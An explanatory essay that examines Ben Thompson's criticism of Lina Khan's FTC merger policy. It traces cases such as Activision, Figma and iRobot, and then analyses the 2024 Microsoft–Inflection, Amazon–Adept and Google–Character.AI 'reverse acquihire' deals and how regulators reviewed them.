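# Ben Thompson on merger enforcement, Lina Khan's FTC and AI "reverse acquihires"

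## Thompson's case against the FTC's merger policy before 2024

Ben Thompson is an American analyst who writes about technology companies' strategy in Stratechery, a newsletter he founded in 2013. He was among the first writers to live off subscriptions to a one-person publication, and according to the podcast Acquired, the newsletter company Substack pitched itself to its first investors as "Stratechery-in-a-box". Thompson argues that hostile merger enforcement pushed the largest technology companies into an odd kind of deal with AI startups, called a reverse acquihire. The large company hires the startup's founders and key staff and pays to license its technology instead of buying the startup, which stays legally separate.

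That argument grew out of Thompson's earlier criticism of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares merger enforcement with the Justice Department and which Lina Khan chaired from June 2021 to January 2025. He had two independent complaints, that Khan's FTC brought weak cases and that blocking acquisitions harms startups.

Two of Thompson's long essays on the subject, *First, Do No Harm* (February 2020) and *Consoles and Competition* (December 2022), are free to read. His pieces on Adobe's bid for the design company Figma and on the FTC's court defeat over the games publisher Activision are available only to paying subscribers. Other readers can see the one-line summaries on Stratechery and the episode notes of his podcast Sharp Tech. They can also read a long passage from his first Figma piece, which the investor Howard Lindzon reproduced in Howie Town's *The Adobe and Figma Breakup*.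 The public material includes his conclusions about the Activision ruling but leaves out most of his reasoning.

### Exits, acquihires and merger review

Startup shareholders can rarely sell their shares before an exit, which is a sale of the company or a stock market listing. Venture funds invest money and engineers accept lower pay in return for stock options, and both wait for an exit to turn their shares into money. Most exits are sales. In *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan*, Khan (2023) said that one in two firms exited by listing in the 1990s, compared with about one in ten now.

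Some of those sales are ordinary acquihires, in which a startup that has failed to find customers sells itself to a large company that mainly wants its team. The product often shuts down, the employees go to work for the buyer, and the investors may recover some of their money.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR Act) requires companies to report large acquisitions to the government before closing them. According to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Welcome to the kill zone?*, Congress passed it because companies were rushing through "midnight mergers" that regulators then struggled to undo. The size threshold, which changes every year, was $94 million in 2020. After filing, the parties normally wait 30 days. If an agency has doubts, it can demand more documents, which extends the wait, often by months.

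If the agency does nothing, the deal can close. To stop it, the agency has to show that it breaks Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bans acquisitions of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition, whether or not the companies had to report them. The FTC can try such a case before its own in-house judge, but that takes so long that it usually also needs a federal court to freeze the deal in the meantime. (Whether the HSR Act covers a deal in which nobody buys the startup is a later question.)

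Merger agreements have deadlines, so delay gives regulators a good deal of power even when their case is weak. Lindzon, an investor in Kustomer, complained that the FTC held up Facebook's $1.1 billion purchase of the company for over a year.

### Khan's reasons

Much of Khan's Stanford speech, in November 2023, was about past antitrust enforcement. In 1956 the Justice Department made AT&T license its existing patents without royalties, and young companies built on Bell Labs technology. In 1998 the government sued Microsoft over its tactics against new firms such as browser makers, and Khan said this left room for Google. She argued that innovation comes from open markets and that enforcement keeps them open.

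Khan worried that incumbents use acquisitions to absorb the companies that might have replaced them. She cited a study in which inventors produced 6 to 11 percent fewer innovations after moving to a large company than they did at smaller ones. She also cited research on "kill zones", which found that venture investment falls in sectors where dominant platforms often buy startups. Founders get a worse price, she said, when they can sell only to a few giant companies. Khan granted that the decline in listings also had causes outside antitrust.

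Her figures on exits came from *Exit Strategy*, a law review article in which Lemley and McCreary (2021) argue that sales to incumbents cut short the technologies that would have displaced them. They add that incumbents often shut down the startups they buy, whether or not they meant to. Their remedies, as summarised in the Network Law Review, go beyond blocking such sales and include easier listings, markets in which founders and investors can sell shares before a listing, and measures that make dominant firms bear the cost their acquisitions impose.

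Khan also defended losing cases, saying that she did not measure success by a perfect court record and that an agency that never brings hard cases lets the law stagnate. Slashdot's *Lina Khan Is Taking on the World's Biggest Tech Companies* reprints her remarks from the Wall Street Journal.

### Acquisitions as a backstop

Thompson made his fullest public defence of acquisitions in Stratechery's *First, Do No Harm*, before Khan chaired the FTC. He was responding to a February 2020 order in which the FTC, under her predecessor Joseph Simons, required Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to hand over information on ten years of acquisitions too small to report.

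Thompson thought acquisitions benefit users, who get a new technology much sooner when a company with a billion customers builds it into its products. Investors can back a technical breakthrough that has no business model, since a large company may buy it anyway. Employees can join a startup that will probably fail, since a larger company is likely to hire them through an acquihire if it does. He thought most of the small deals under review were acquihires of this kind, and he called the large companies a "backstop" for people who take chances. Severe limits on acquisitions, he argued, would therefore slow the spread of new technology, reduce funding for risky technology, and make unemployment the normal result of a startup's failure. They would also hurt challengers such as Snapchat, which got several of its best-known features by buying smaller companies.

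The claim about investors conflicts with Khan's kill-zone research. If frequent acquisitions attract speculative money, funding should be healthier where the giants buy most. The claim about users is easier to reconcile with the study of inventors, because that study counts inventions, while Thompson cares about how many people use them. He argued at a Justice Department workshop the same month that even a small advance is a massive benefit once a hundred million people have it (*Venture Capital and Antitrust*, transcript, 2020).

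Thompson accepted merger control in principle. He opposed Facebook's purchase of the teen app tbh in 2017, and in 2018 he called its purchase of Instagram the greatest regulatory failure of the decade. *First, Do No Harm* sketches a rule that a company whose market power comes from the size of its user base should not buy another whose user base is significant and growing. But he doubted that anyone could apply it. Instagram had 30 million users and no revenue when Facebook bought it, so a regulator would have had to forecast years ahead.

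That leaves him closer to Khan than his tone suggests. Both object to an incumbent buying its future rival, but they differ on how common such deals are and on what the economy loses when a regulator guesses wrong. Thompson's answer relied on a prediction that the age of new challengers was probably over, with Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Google as entrenched as the old Detroit carmakers. If so, blocking acquisitions gains little. This part of the essay has held up poorly, because ChatGPT appeared less than three years later from a company outside that group.

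### The Activision case

Of the FTC's suits, Thompson most openly attacked the one filed in December 2022 to block Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of Activision Blizzard, publisher of the Call of Duty games. Microsoft makes the Xbox console, so the merger was largely "vertical", joining a supplier to a company that distributes its products. The FTC alleged that Microsoft would withhold or degrade Activision's games on rival consoles, subscription services and cloud gaming services.

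Stratechery's *Consoles and Competition* argues that pulling Call of Duty from PlayStation would destroy much of what Microsoft had just bought. Microsoft was paying a multiple of Activision's revenue, which included billions of dollars from games sold on Sony's console. That is why it readily offered Sony a ten-year contract. The article also describes how the way to win in consoles kept changing over forty years. By 2022, Thompson argued, Sony had won by owning studios and keeping their games exclusive, while independent developers had to publish on every console whatever the terms. A rival could respond only with its own studios or a new business model. Microsoft's new model was Game Pass, a subscription that offered new games on many devices for a flat fee. Thompson thought the FTC was outlawing this competition before it arrived by treating subscriptions and cloud gaming as markets to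 protect from Microsoft.

Thompson conceded that the deal deserved careful review and that regulators could reasonably insist that Activision's games stay on other platforms. He also admitted that his argument from price covers games already on sale. It is weaker for future games, and Microsoft had made future titles exclusive after buying another publisher, ZeniMax.

Thompson overstated his case on that earlier deal. He accused the FTC of claiming that Microsoft had lied to European regulators, but in the announcement quoted in *FTC Sues Microsoft to Block Activision Blizzard Purchase*, the FTC said only that Microsoft had assured them it had no incentive to withhold games. The European Commission did weaken the FTC's point by saying that its approval had not relied on any such statement. Thompson's comparison with Sony also drew criticism. Birchtree reports that his podcast co-host, Andrew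 Sharp, thought it ridiculous to equate buying small studios and building them up with buying the biggest publisher in the business.

On July 11, 2023, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley denied the FTC's motion for a preliminary injunction against Microsoft's acquisition of Activision. Fortune (2023) reported her finding that the evidence pointed to more consumer access to Call of Duty. The law firm Proskauer (2023) highlighted a passage in her ruling which said that Microsoft's economist had identified material flaws in the FTC's model and that the FTC had chosen not to address them. Mintz's *Judge Denies FTC’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction in Microsoft’s Acquisition of Activision* (2023) counts the ruling as the agencies' fourth recent loss on a vertical theory. Thompson's published summary says that the totality of Microsoft's win called the FTC's legitimacy into question and might lead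 to more acquisitions. A unanimous appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2025, and the FTC dropped the case that month.

The complaint about weak cases holds up well here, with two qualifications. First, Brookings' *Does tech need a regulatory antitrust alternative after the Microsoft-Activision decision?* (2023) blames judges for setting an extraordinarily high burden of proof. If that is right, the weakness lay partly in the law. Second, the concern about cloud gaming had some basis. The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) blocked the original deal on that ground and cleared it only after Microsoft changed who would hold the cloud rights. Thompson called the revised deal a win for the CMA.

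None of this shows that enforcement hurts startups, because Activision was a listed company more than forty years old. The ruling is relevant to startups mainly because of what buyers concluded from it. A buyer has a reason to design a deal around merger review only if it still fears that review. Thompson thought the defeat might bring more acquisitions, while Brookings expected the agencies' aggressive stance to deter some mergers even as they kept losing.

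### Adobe and Figma

Figma is a much closer test of the claim about startups. Its software lets teams design apps and websites together in a browser. In September 2022 Adobe, the maker of Photoshop and Illustrator, agreed to buy Figma for $20 billion, about 50 times Figma's annual revenue.

In his first piece, in the passage Lindzon reproduced, Thompson explained the price by calling Figma the coming "operating system for design". He argued that Adobe would eventually have to work on Figma's terms, so it was paying to stay independent. He did not think the two competed much directly, because Adobe's own rival product, XD, had already lost. He saw a threat to future competition from challengers to Photoshop and Illustrator that other developers would have built on top of Figma, because he suspected that Adobe would favour its own tools. He offered this respectable antitrust theory while reporting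 that Adobe had a good chance in court.

Investors were less conflicted. In *Why Figma is Worth $20B And Other Observations From The Adobe Acquisition* (2022), Hunter Walk told Khan not to intervene, arguing that fewer startups will challenge a market leader if the leader can never buy them.

The decisive objections came from Europe. In November 2023 the CMA provisionally found that the merger had led Adobe to abandon new product design software that could have competed more closely with Figma. It wanted Adobe to give up assets, source code and engineers. Adobe refused, and the companies called off the deal on December 18, while the European Commission was still investigating. Adobe paid Figma a $1 billion termination fee. In the United States, the Justice Department examined the merger and never sued. Khan's FTC did not handle the case, though it gets much of the credit and blame.

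In his summary that week, Thompson wrote that the Figma acquisition "probably shouldn't have gone through", but that regulators had reached the right outcome for arguably the wrong reasons, which worried him about innovation in the long run. The notes to that week's episode of Sharp Tech also mention both legitimate competition concerns about this merger and uncertainty for startups as mergers in general become harder.

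The investor Ben Braverman assumed at the time that venture funds owned 40 percent of Figma, and calculated that $8 billion would not return to their backers and so would not reach new startups over the next two or three years. Figma then listed in the summer of 2025 at a valuation above $19 billion, and its shares soared. Thompson puts its peak valuation at $56.3 billion, while Jing, writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, says it was briefly near $68 billion. Khan called the listing a reminder of how much value startups can create when giants do not buy them. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla replied that she had no business overriding founders, employees and investors, and that she was claiming after the fact to have foreseen the result.

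The shares then collapsed. By June 2026 Figma was worth less than $10 billion, under half of Adobe's offer, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Figma CEO Dylan Field About Design and AI*. Thompson attributed the fall largely to investors' belief that AI would hurt the company. Field told him he had been more open to selling in 2022 because he could not tell whether AI would shrink Figma's business to a tenth of its size or multiply it a hundredfold. The purpose of an exit is to move that risk from the founders and staff to a buyer who can carry it. Shareholders who sold near the peak got far more than Adobe had offered, while those who held on did far worse. The share prices don't show whether designers got better or cheaper software from two separate companies, which was what mattered to the regulators.

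### Amazon and iRobot

Amazon agreed in August 2022 to buy iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba robot vacuum, for about $1.7 billion. The CMA cleared the purchase. The European Commission objected in November 2023 that Amazon could restrict rival vacuum makers' access to its online marketplace, and the FTC kept its own investigation open. The companies abandoned the deal in late January 2024, and iRobot laid off nearly a third of its staff. In December 2025 it filed for bankruptcy under a plan that handed the company to Picea, its Chinese contract manufacturer.

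iRobot's bankruptcy gave critics of merger enforcement a strong example. ITIF's *Amazon and iRobot*, from a Washington think tank that opposed the FTC's approach, had already blamed regulators in 2024 for the layoffs and for helping subsidised Chinese competitors, and the bankruptcy made that charge look prescient. But by ITIF's own account, iRobot was in dire financial trouble while the deal was still alive, and took out a $200 million loan in July 2023. The regulators did not cause that trouble, although a long review gave it time to get worse. They did prevent a rescue, but nobody knows how many of the jobs Amazon would have kept. Defenders of the decision can also say that the Commission was concerned with other vacuum makers and their customers, and that iRobot's failure does not show whether that concern was justified.

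The case is also weaker evidence about startups than its popularity suggests. iRobot went public in 2005, so its early investors had their exit long before the proposed acquisition.

### Why two deals cannot settle it

Jing's objection to the argument over Figma, that one outcome gives no base rate, applies to both companies. Nobody has followed a large set of fast-growing startups, some bought and some blocked from selling, for five or ten years to compare what became of them and their markets. The closest research covers mergers that went through. The economist John Kwoka pooled dozens of such studies and found that a clear majority of the mergers raised prices, which suggests that enforcers have been too lenient. But most of that work covers established competitors and short-run prices, and it is hardest to apply to young companies that might become important later. Jing thinks venture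 funds should pay for the missing startup study, since they hold the records of offers, refusals and returns.

Even that study would miss the part of Thompson's claim about decisions made years before any exit, such as whether an engineer leaves a safe job or a fund backs a technology with no obvious customers. The evidence for that part would be in startup founding and funding rates, but interest rates were sharply changing both in the same years.

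It would also leave out what buyers do instead. When the Figma deal collapsed, the investor Will Quist expected large companies to buy startups earlier, before they were obviously great. The technology writer Om Malik, quoted in *Adobe Abandons Figma Acquisition* (2023), expected investors to crowd into the few startups that could go public. He also wrote that a large company could do as Microsoft had done with OpenAI and get the benefits of buying a startup "without the regulatory headaches". Three months later Microsoft hired most of the staff of another AI startup, Inflection.

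## The Inflection, Adept and Character.AI deals of 2024

### Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff

Microsoft had already tried to hire an AI company's staff in November 2023. On a Friday that month, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. By late Sunday night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would join Microsoft along with colleagues. Robison (2024), in *Why Microsoft's surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection*, reports that Nadella offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI, but that the offer became moot when Altman got his old job back.

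While the offer still stood, Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain* that one could argue Microsoft had "just acquired OpenAI for $0 and zero risk of an antitrust lawsuit". Microsoft already held a permanent license to OpenAI's technology, including the source code and trained models, except for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as a person). It lacked a team that could keep developing that technology if OpenAI collapsed. If it had also hired OpenAI's staff, it would have had nearly everything a buyer wants from a startup without owning the company.

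Thompson mentions antitrust only in passing in that article and mostly blames OpenAI's nonprofit structure and the price of computing power. He wrote that OpenAI had barred itself from ordinary venture capital, so it gave Microsoft rights to its technology in exchange for credits on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. He expected AI to benefit mainly the biggest companies, at least for some years, because hardly anyone else could raise enough money. Thompson had therefore set out the main alternative to the antitrust explanation four months before the Inflection deal.

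### What Microsoft paid for at Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, the AI lab Google bought in 2014, and Hoffman had co-founded LinkedIn and sat on Microsoft's board. Their product was Pi, an unusually sympathetic chatbot. In June 2023 the company raised $1.3 billion at a $4 billion valuation, according to VentureBeat's *Inflection AI sets off fireworks with $1.3 billion funding*, and Microsoft was among the lead investors.

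On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman to run its consumer AI business, Simonyan as his chief scientist, and several of their colleagues. It ultimately hired nearly all of Inflection's roughly 70 employees. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists four agreements that accompanied the job offers. Together they gave Microsoft most of what it would have got by buying the company.

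Microsoft's largest payment to Inflection was $620 million for a non-exclusive license to use its technology and sell access to its models through Azure. Inflection could still sell the same models through other cloud companies, as Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech* explains. The Decoder's *Microsoft's $650 million Inflection deal could be a ploy* found the fee excessive for models that lagged behind those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

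The license was useful even if Microsoft never ran the models. Engineers who rebuild at a new employer what they built at the old one risk lawsuits over who owns the work. In *This is Expensive Coffee*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes a passage from the news site The Information in which a Microsoft source said the company paid partly to protect itself against such claims from Inflection's investors.

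Microsoft paid about $30 million more for Inflection and its shareholders to waive any claims over the hiring. (Fast Company's *Microsoft's Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion* puts this payment at $33 million.) Microsoft also enlarged an existing line of credit to Inflection, reportedly worth $140 million, and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money. It agreed to lend back to Inflection some of the engineers it had just hired, to give technical support during a transition period.

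These payments do not include employee pay. Suleyman's package included Microsoft stock that vests over ten years, and Microsoft based its size partly on how much Inflection equity he owned. In an acquisition, a founder would receive that value as payment for his shares. A source with direct knowledge of the deal told Fast Company that the total, including pay, probably exceeded $1 billion.

### How the investors got their money back

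Microsoft paid Inflection, which used the money to pay its shareholders, whereas in an ordinary acquisition the buyer pays the shareholders directly for their shares. Investors in Inflection's first large round, of $225 million, were to receive 1.5 times what they had put in, and those in the $1.3 billion round were to receive 1.1 times. They also kept their shares in what remained of the company.

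Paying both rounds in full at those rates would cost about $1.77 billion, nearly three times what Microsoft paid for the license and waiver. Cash that Inflection had raised but not yet spent may have covered part of the difference. Siegler suspected that much of the original investment had come as cloud computing credits, which would leave less cash to repay. The internal document that Fast Company saw budgeted only $380 million for buying back shares. According to all of these accounts, investors did not lose money, but the accounts don't establish how much cash changed hands.

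A 10 percent return in nine months is decent for a company in trouble but poor for a venture investment, since funds rely on a few huge successes to cover their many failures. Still, the deal provided much of the "backstop" that Thompson had said in 2020 he wanted from acquisitions, because the staff got new jobs and the investors could put their money into something else. This kind of deal remained possible even if merger enforcement had closed off ordinary acquisitions.

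Some of the beneficiaries were also close to the buyer. Microsoft had invested in both of Inflection's funding rounds, though others supplied most of the money, and Hoffman was a director of both companies. Robison points out that Hoffman would have had to recuse himself from any decision about a formal acquisition, but because this deal was officially something else, it was unclear how it had come about.

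### Thompson's reading in March 2024

That week, Thompson published an analysis for subscribers titled "Microsoft and Inflection AI, Inflection Oddities, The Acquisition That Isn't". In its public summary, he wrote that Microsoft was acquiring Inflection "in everything but name", and that this made everything about the deal very strange. The notes to his podcast Sharp Tech list a discussion of the logic behind a "bizarre arrangement".

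Siegler credits Thompson, among others, with pointing out one of the oddities of the Inflection deal. Inflection had boasted of around 22,000 H100s, Nvidia chips then in high demand. Siegler calculated that at about $30,000 each, they would be worth $660 million, almost exactly what Microsoft had agreed to pay. The match is probably less meaningful than it looks. According to Daily Maverick (2024), Inflection was seeking a partial refund from CoreWeave, its cloud provider, which suggests that it rented at least some of its computing power and had no chips of that value to sell.

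The public summary does not mention regulators. Two months later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Satya Nadella About Aligning Microsoft and AI*, Thompson brought up the Inflection staff only as a sign that Microsoft wanted alternatives to OpenAI's models. He had recognised the Inflection deal as a disguised acquisition at once, but his public writing from that spring offers little evidence that he already blamed the FTC for the disguise.

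Other writers did blame Washington straight away. Om Malik, who had foreseen this kind of deal when Adobe gave up on Figma, called the license fee a way around official hostility to large technology companies buying startups, in Om.co's *Microsoft's Brazen AI Inflection* (2024). Robison found it impossible to imagine Microsoft buying Inflection without a challenge. Two months before the deal, the FTC had opened an inquiry into Microsoft's $13 billion partnership with OpenAI, so Microsoft had every reason to expect attention. (It got some anyway, since the FTC later investigated the Inflection deal too.)

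Microsoft gave the CMA a different reason. It said buying Inflection outright was not an option because that would not have produced any material synergies. It already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want Pi, Pi's users or another trademark. The CMA thought Microsoft's internal documents partly supported this and noted additional motives, which are redacted in the published decision.

Microsoft had an obvious interest in giving a merger regulator that answer, but the answer is not absurd. A company that wants only the team has no reason to take on an unprofitable product. Buyers in ordinary acquihires have the same problem, but they usually buy the startup and close the product. Microsoft's answer explains why it did not want Pi, but is less convincing as a reason for designing a $650 million set of agreements to avoid owning it.

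### Adept and Character.AI

Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, another AI startup, in June 2024, and Google made one in August with Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional characters or build their own. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had previously worked at Google. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design underlying ChatGPT and its rivals.

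| | Microsoft and Inflection | Amazon and Adept | Google and Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | About $650 million, plus salaries and stock | Not announced | $2.7 billion |
| People hired | Two of three founders and nearly all of about 70 staff | Founders and some staff | Both founders and some of the research team |
| License | Non-exclusive, with the right to sell the models on Azure | License to its technology | License to its technology |
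| Investor return | 1.5 times the first large round, 1.1 times the second | Not announced | Not announced |
| Left behind | A smaller company selling AI services to businesses | Adept, as a separate company | About 100 employees under an interim chief executive |

The prices suggest that the Inflection and Character.AI deals were different kinds of sale. Microsoft's payments to Inflection came to about a sixth of the startup's last valuation. Google paid 2.7 times the $1 billion at which investors had valued Character.AI in March 2023, when it had no revenue. Character.AI had since discussed raising money at more than $5 billion, but *Google's hiring of Character.AI's founders is the latest sign* (Goldman, 2024) reports that the round never happened. A buyer rescuing a failing company does not normally pay almost three times its last agreed price. Google may have paid that much because it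 badly wanted Shazeer back, but that would still mean Character.AI had something valuable to sell and was not simply desperate.

### The companies left behind

Inflection had far fewer people and a new chief executive, Sean White, formerly of Mozilla. It turned to building and adjusting AI models for business customers. The Verge's *Microsoft reuses its OpenAI playbook* called the new plan entirely dependent on Microsoft, although Inflection said it would also offer its models on other cloud services. A year later, Siegler wrote in *Dispatch 049* that one no longer heard much from the company.

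Inflection survived, and so did its chatbot, Pi, which Robison had described as soon to be extinct. Pi was still available more than two years after its launch, when a reviewer tried it for Tom's Guide's *I just tried the emotionally intelligent chatbot*. But Inflection fell well short of its original ambition to challenge OpenAI.

Far more of the staff stayed behind at Character.AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025) describes a staff retreat in Napa, California, days after the founders left. Dominic Perella, who had just gone from general counsel to interim chief executive, was prepared for about 100 employees to yell at him. They questioned him hard about the company's future.

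A company that buys a whole startup takes on its employees, even if it later dismisses some, and usually pays for the shares they have earned. In a reverse acquihire, the buyer chooses whom to hire. The other employees keep their jobs at a startup that has lost its founders, and any payment for their shares depends on what the startup does with the license fee. Thompson made the employees left behind central to his argument in 2025.

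### Could the startups have carried on?

The main alternative to the antitrust explanation is that the startups could not afford to keep training leading AI models. Training one takes thousands of expensive chips for months, and the company has to start again on a larger scale when a rival releases a better one.

The best evidence comes from Inflection. Hoffman and Suleyman were already discussing the company's uncertain future in the fall of 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inside Startup Inflection AI's 2024 Decision to Join Microsoft* (2025), an excerpt from Gary Rivlin's book *AI Valley*. Rivlin writes in *Microsoft, Google, and Beyond* that by early 2024 the founders had realised they needed another $2 billion for the next twelve months alone, and perhaps $4 billion or $6 billion after that. Microsoft, Google and Meta could each draw on tens of billions in cash. Suleyman concluded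 that no consumer AI startup would make it over the next five to ten years.

Pi gave investors little reason to supply such sums. It had about a million daily users and, in The Verge's words, "no real revenue to speak of". The CMA found that Pi's general abilities were broadly comparable to those of many competitors, but that Inflection, unlike many of them, had not materially increased its user numbers or sustained them. Rivals could easily copy the features Inflection was working on.

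The Information thought Inflection had probably spent little of its $1.3 billion, though Parmy Olson wondered in Advisor Perspectives' *AI Assembly Line Ends With Microsoft, Google, Meta* (2024) whether the money had run out. The founders seem to have stopped while they could still repay their investors, because they did not expect to win. Rivlin's account draws a good deal on people with a reason to call the outcome inevitable. Hoffman is the main character of Rivlin's book, and a founder who has left his company for a large employer will naturally prefer to say that nobody could have succeeded.

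Other model startups were still raising money, although Goldman took the three deals as a sign that the AI startup boom was beginning to collapse. The same article reports that Cohere had just raised $500 million and that Mistral had raised $645 million in June at a $6 billion valuation. Both had modest revenue or faced doubts about it. Investors were choosing among model companies, and Inflection's slow growth made it hard to back. A shortage of money is therefore a strong explanation for Inflection's deal and a weaker one for Character.AI's, given what Google paid. Too little is public about the terms of Adept's deal to judge.

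Even at Inflection, the shortage of money explains only why the founders wanted to stop. A startup that cannot afford to continue can sell itself, as thousands have done, and its lack of money gives the buyer no reason to avoid owning it. Siegler combined the two explanations in *What Was the Point of Inflection?* the week the deal came out: the team was probably ready to give up, and selling to Microsoft was the obvious way to do so, but Microsoft could not buy the company in the regulatory climate of the time.

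Fear of Khan's FTC is a good explanation for that choice of structure, but not the only one. Malik noted that smaller public companies had regularly used the same structure for their own "acquisitions", and they had much less to fear from regulators than Microsoft did. Speed is another explanation. Even under a friendly FTC, a purchase of this size would normally have had to wait for merger review, while other employers tried to recruit the staff of a startup everyone knew was for sale. Microsoft hired Suleyman's team directly and had them at work as soon as it announced the deal.

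If hostility from the FTC's leadership was the main cause of such deals, they should have become rarer after Khan left in January 2025. Siegler expected this that March, writing that ordinary acquisitions seemed "back on the menu".

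## What regulators could do about the deals, 2024 to 2026

A deal that escapes the HSR Act's waiting period can still be illegal under Section 7 of the Clayton Act. Thompson assumes that a company can avoid merger review by hiring a startup's staff and licensing its technology. Regulators in Britain, the EU and Germany all examined Microsoft's deal with Inflection in 2024 and concluded that it was a merger.

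### The CMA's Inflection decision

Britain does not require companies to report mergers, so Microsoft had no filing to avoid there. CMA staff look for deals worth investigating, and they picked this one. The CMA opened its formal investigation on July 16, 2024, and reached a decision on September 4, more than five months after Microsoft announced the hires.

The CMA first had to decide whether the Inflection deal was a "relevant merger situation", the legal test for whether its merger powers cover a deal. The test requires that two "enterprises" have stopped being distinct. British law defines an enterprise as all or part of a business's activities, so Inflection's survival as a legal entity does not matter. Buying "bare assets" doesn't count, a distinction the CMA took from a 2015 Supreme Court case about SeaFrance, a ferry company that had shut down. A buyer acquires an enterprise if it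 gets more than it could have by buying equipment and hiring people separately on the open market, and if the extra value comes from those assets having worked together before.

Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets from Inflection. Each employee it hired had resigned and accepted an individual offer. No offer depended on how many colleagues accepted, and some people stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere. Inflection still owned its technology and ran Pi.

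The CMA was not persuaded. Microsoft could make the job offers only once Inflection had signed the waiver of legal claims, which made the hires part of one arrangement. Microsoft also got a team with its own projects and ways of working that could start on Copilot immediately, which it could not have assembled by recruiting people one at a time. The CMA reasoned that AI products go out of date so fast that the people developing them are the core of the business. It therefore held that the team and its know-how were enough on their own to make an enterprise. The license and Microsoft's access to Inflection's computing clusters strengthened that conclusion.

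The deal also had to be big enough for the CMA to review. Inflection's British revenue was too small, so the CMA used an alternative test, which is met if the merging businesses together supply at least 25 percent of some product or service in Britain and the merger adds to that share. The CMA has wide freedom to choose the service and the measure. It used British visits to chatbot websites during February 2024, of which Microsoft and Inflection together had 60 to 70 percent and Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had less than 5 percent.

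Nearly all of the rest was ChatGPT. Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot, also had less than 5 percent, and the CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because an investment in 2019 had given Microsoft material influence over OpenAI. Without OpenAI, the two companies would have had under 10 percent between them, and the CMA would have needed a different measure. Its jurisdiction over this deal therefore owed a lot to an older one. (Since January 2025 the CMA has had another route. It can review a deal if one party has a British share of at least 33 percent and British revenue above £350 million and the other has some connection to Britain, even if they don't compete.)

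The CMA concluded that it could review the deal but found no realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, ranked tenth of the 14 the CMA compared, well behind the ninth, and its share stayed flat from January to April 2024 while many rivals grew. Microsoft's internal documents seldom mentioned Inflection. Several competitors knew too little about Pi to judge the emotional intelligence that was supposed to set it apart, and others said their own chatbots had some too. Inflection had also begun planning to sell models to businesses, but the potential customers the CMA contacted saw nothing in them that more established suppliers lacked.

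Nobody had asked the CMA to assume that Inflection was about to fail, so it compared the deal with what would have happened if Inflection had carried on as before, and still found no problem. The deal's unusual structure did not prevent a review in Britain, and the CMA would very probably have cleared an ordinary purchase on the same evidence.

The other two European regulators agreed that the deal was a merger but could not take the case further. As Fridman recounts in *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, a 2026 student comment in the University of Chicago Law Review, the European Commission found that Microsoft had taken everything needed to transfer Inflection's market position, and that Inflection had then moved into a different business. Seven EU countries had asked the Commission to review the deal, which was too small for its normal thresholds. They withdrew their requests in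 September 2024, after the EU's highest court ruled that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. Germany's competition authority did not proceed because Inflection had no substantial operations in Germany.

### Investments in AI labs

Cloud companies have also invested billions in AI labs without taking over their staff. By the end of 2024, Microsoft had put $13.75 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon had committed $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion to Anthropic, according to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). These investments raise a different question from the Inflection deal, because the labs kept their founders and went on competing.

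The CMA looked at four such partnerships and took none of them further. In May 2024 it decided that Microsoft had not gained material influence over the French lab Mistral, and that November it decided the same about Google and Anthropic. Amazon's investment in Anthropic failed the size tests in September 2024. The Microsoft and OpenAI inquiry lasted until March 2025, when the CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 but had never moved from influence to control, so there was no new merger to review. The CMA had treated Microsoft's hiring of about 70 people as a merger, but not Amazon's investment, which stood at $4 billion when the CMA ruled. Hiring was therefore a poor way for Microsoft to stay outside British merger law, if that was its main aim.

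The FTC's inquiry was a study under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand information from companies without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. Staff published the results on January 17, 2025, in Khan's last days as chair. The investors had received significant equity and some rights to revenue, along with varying rights to be consulted or to exclusive treatment. The labs had to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services, much like the exchange Thompson had described at OpenAI in 2023.

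The FTC staff thought such partnerships might limit other developers' access to chips and engineers, make it harder for the labs to change cloud providers, and give the investors confidential information useful for their own competing models. Khan made the same points more firmly in the FTC's announcement, saying the partnerships can "create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". But the staff described these concerns only as areas to watch and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, the Republican commissioner who was about to succeed Khan, dissented in part. Seven months later, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), still considered the report's significance uncertain.

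### The American inquiries into the 2024 deals

Neither Microsoft nor Inflection filed an HSR notice. In June 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid one. Fridman notes that the FTC had published no findings by May 2026. Reuters reported in July 2024 that the FTC had also informally asked Amazon about its deal with Adept. In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had broken antitrust law in its deal with Character.AI.

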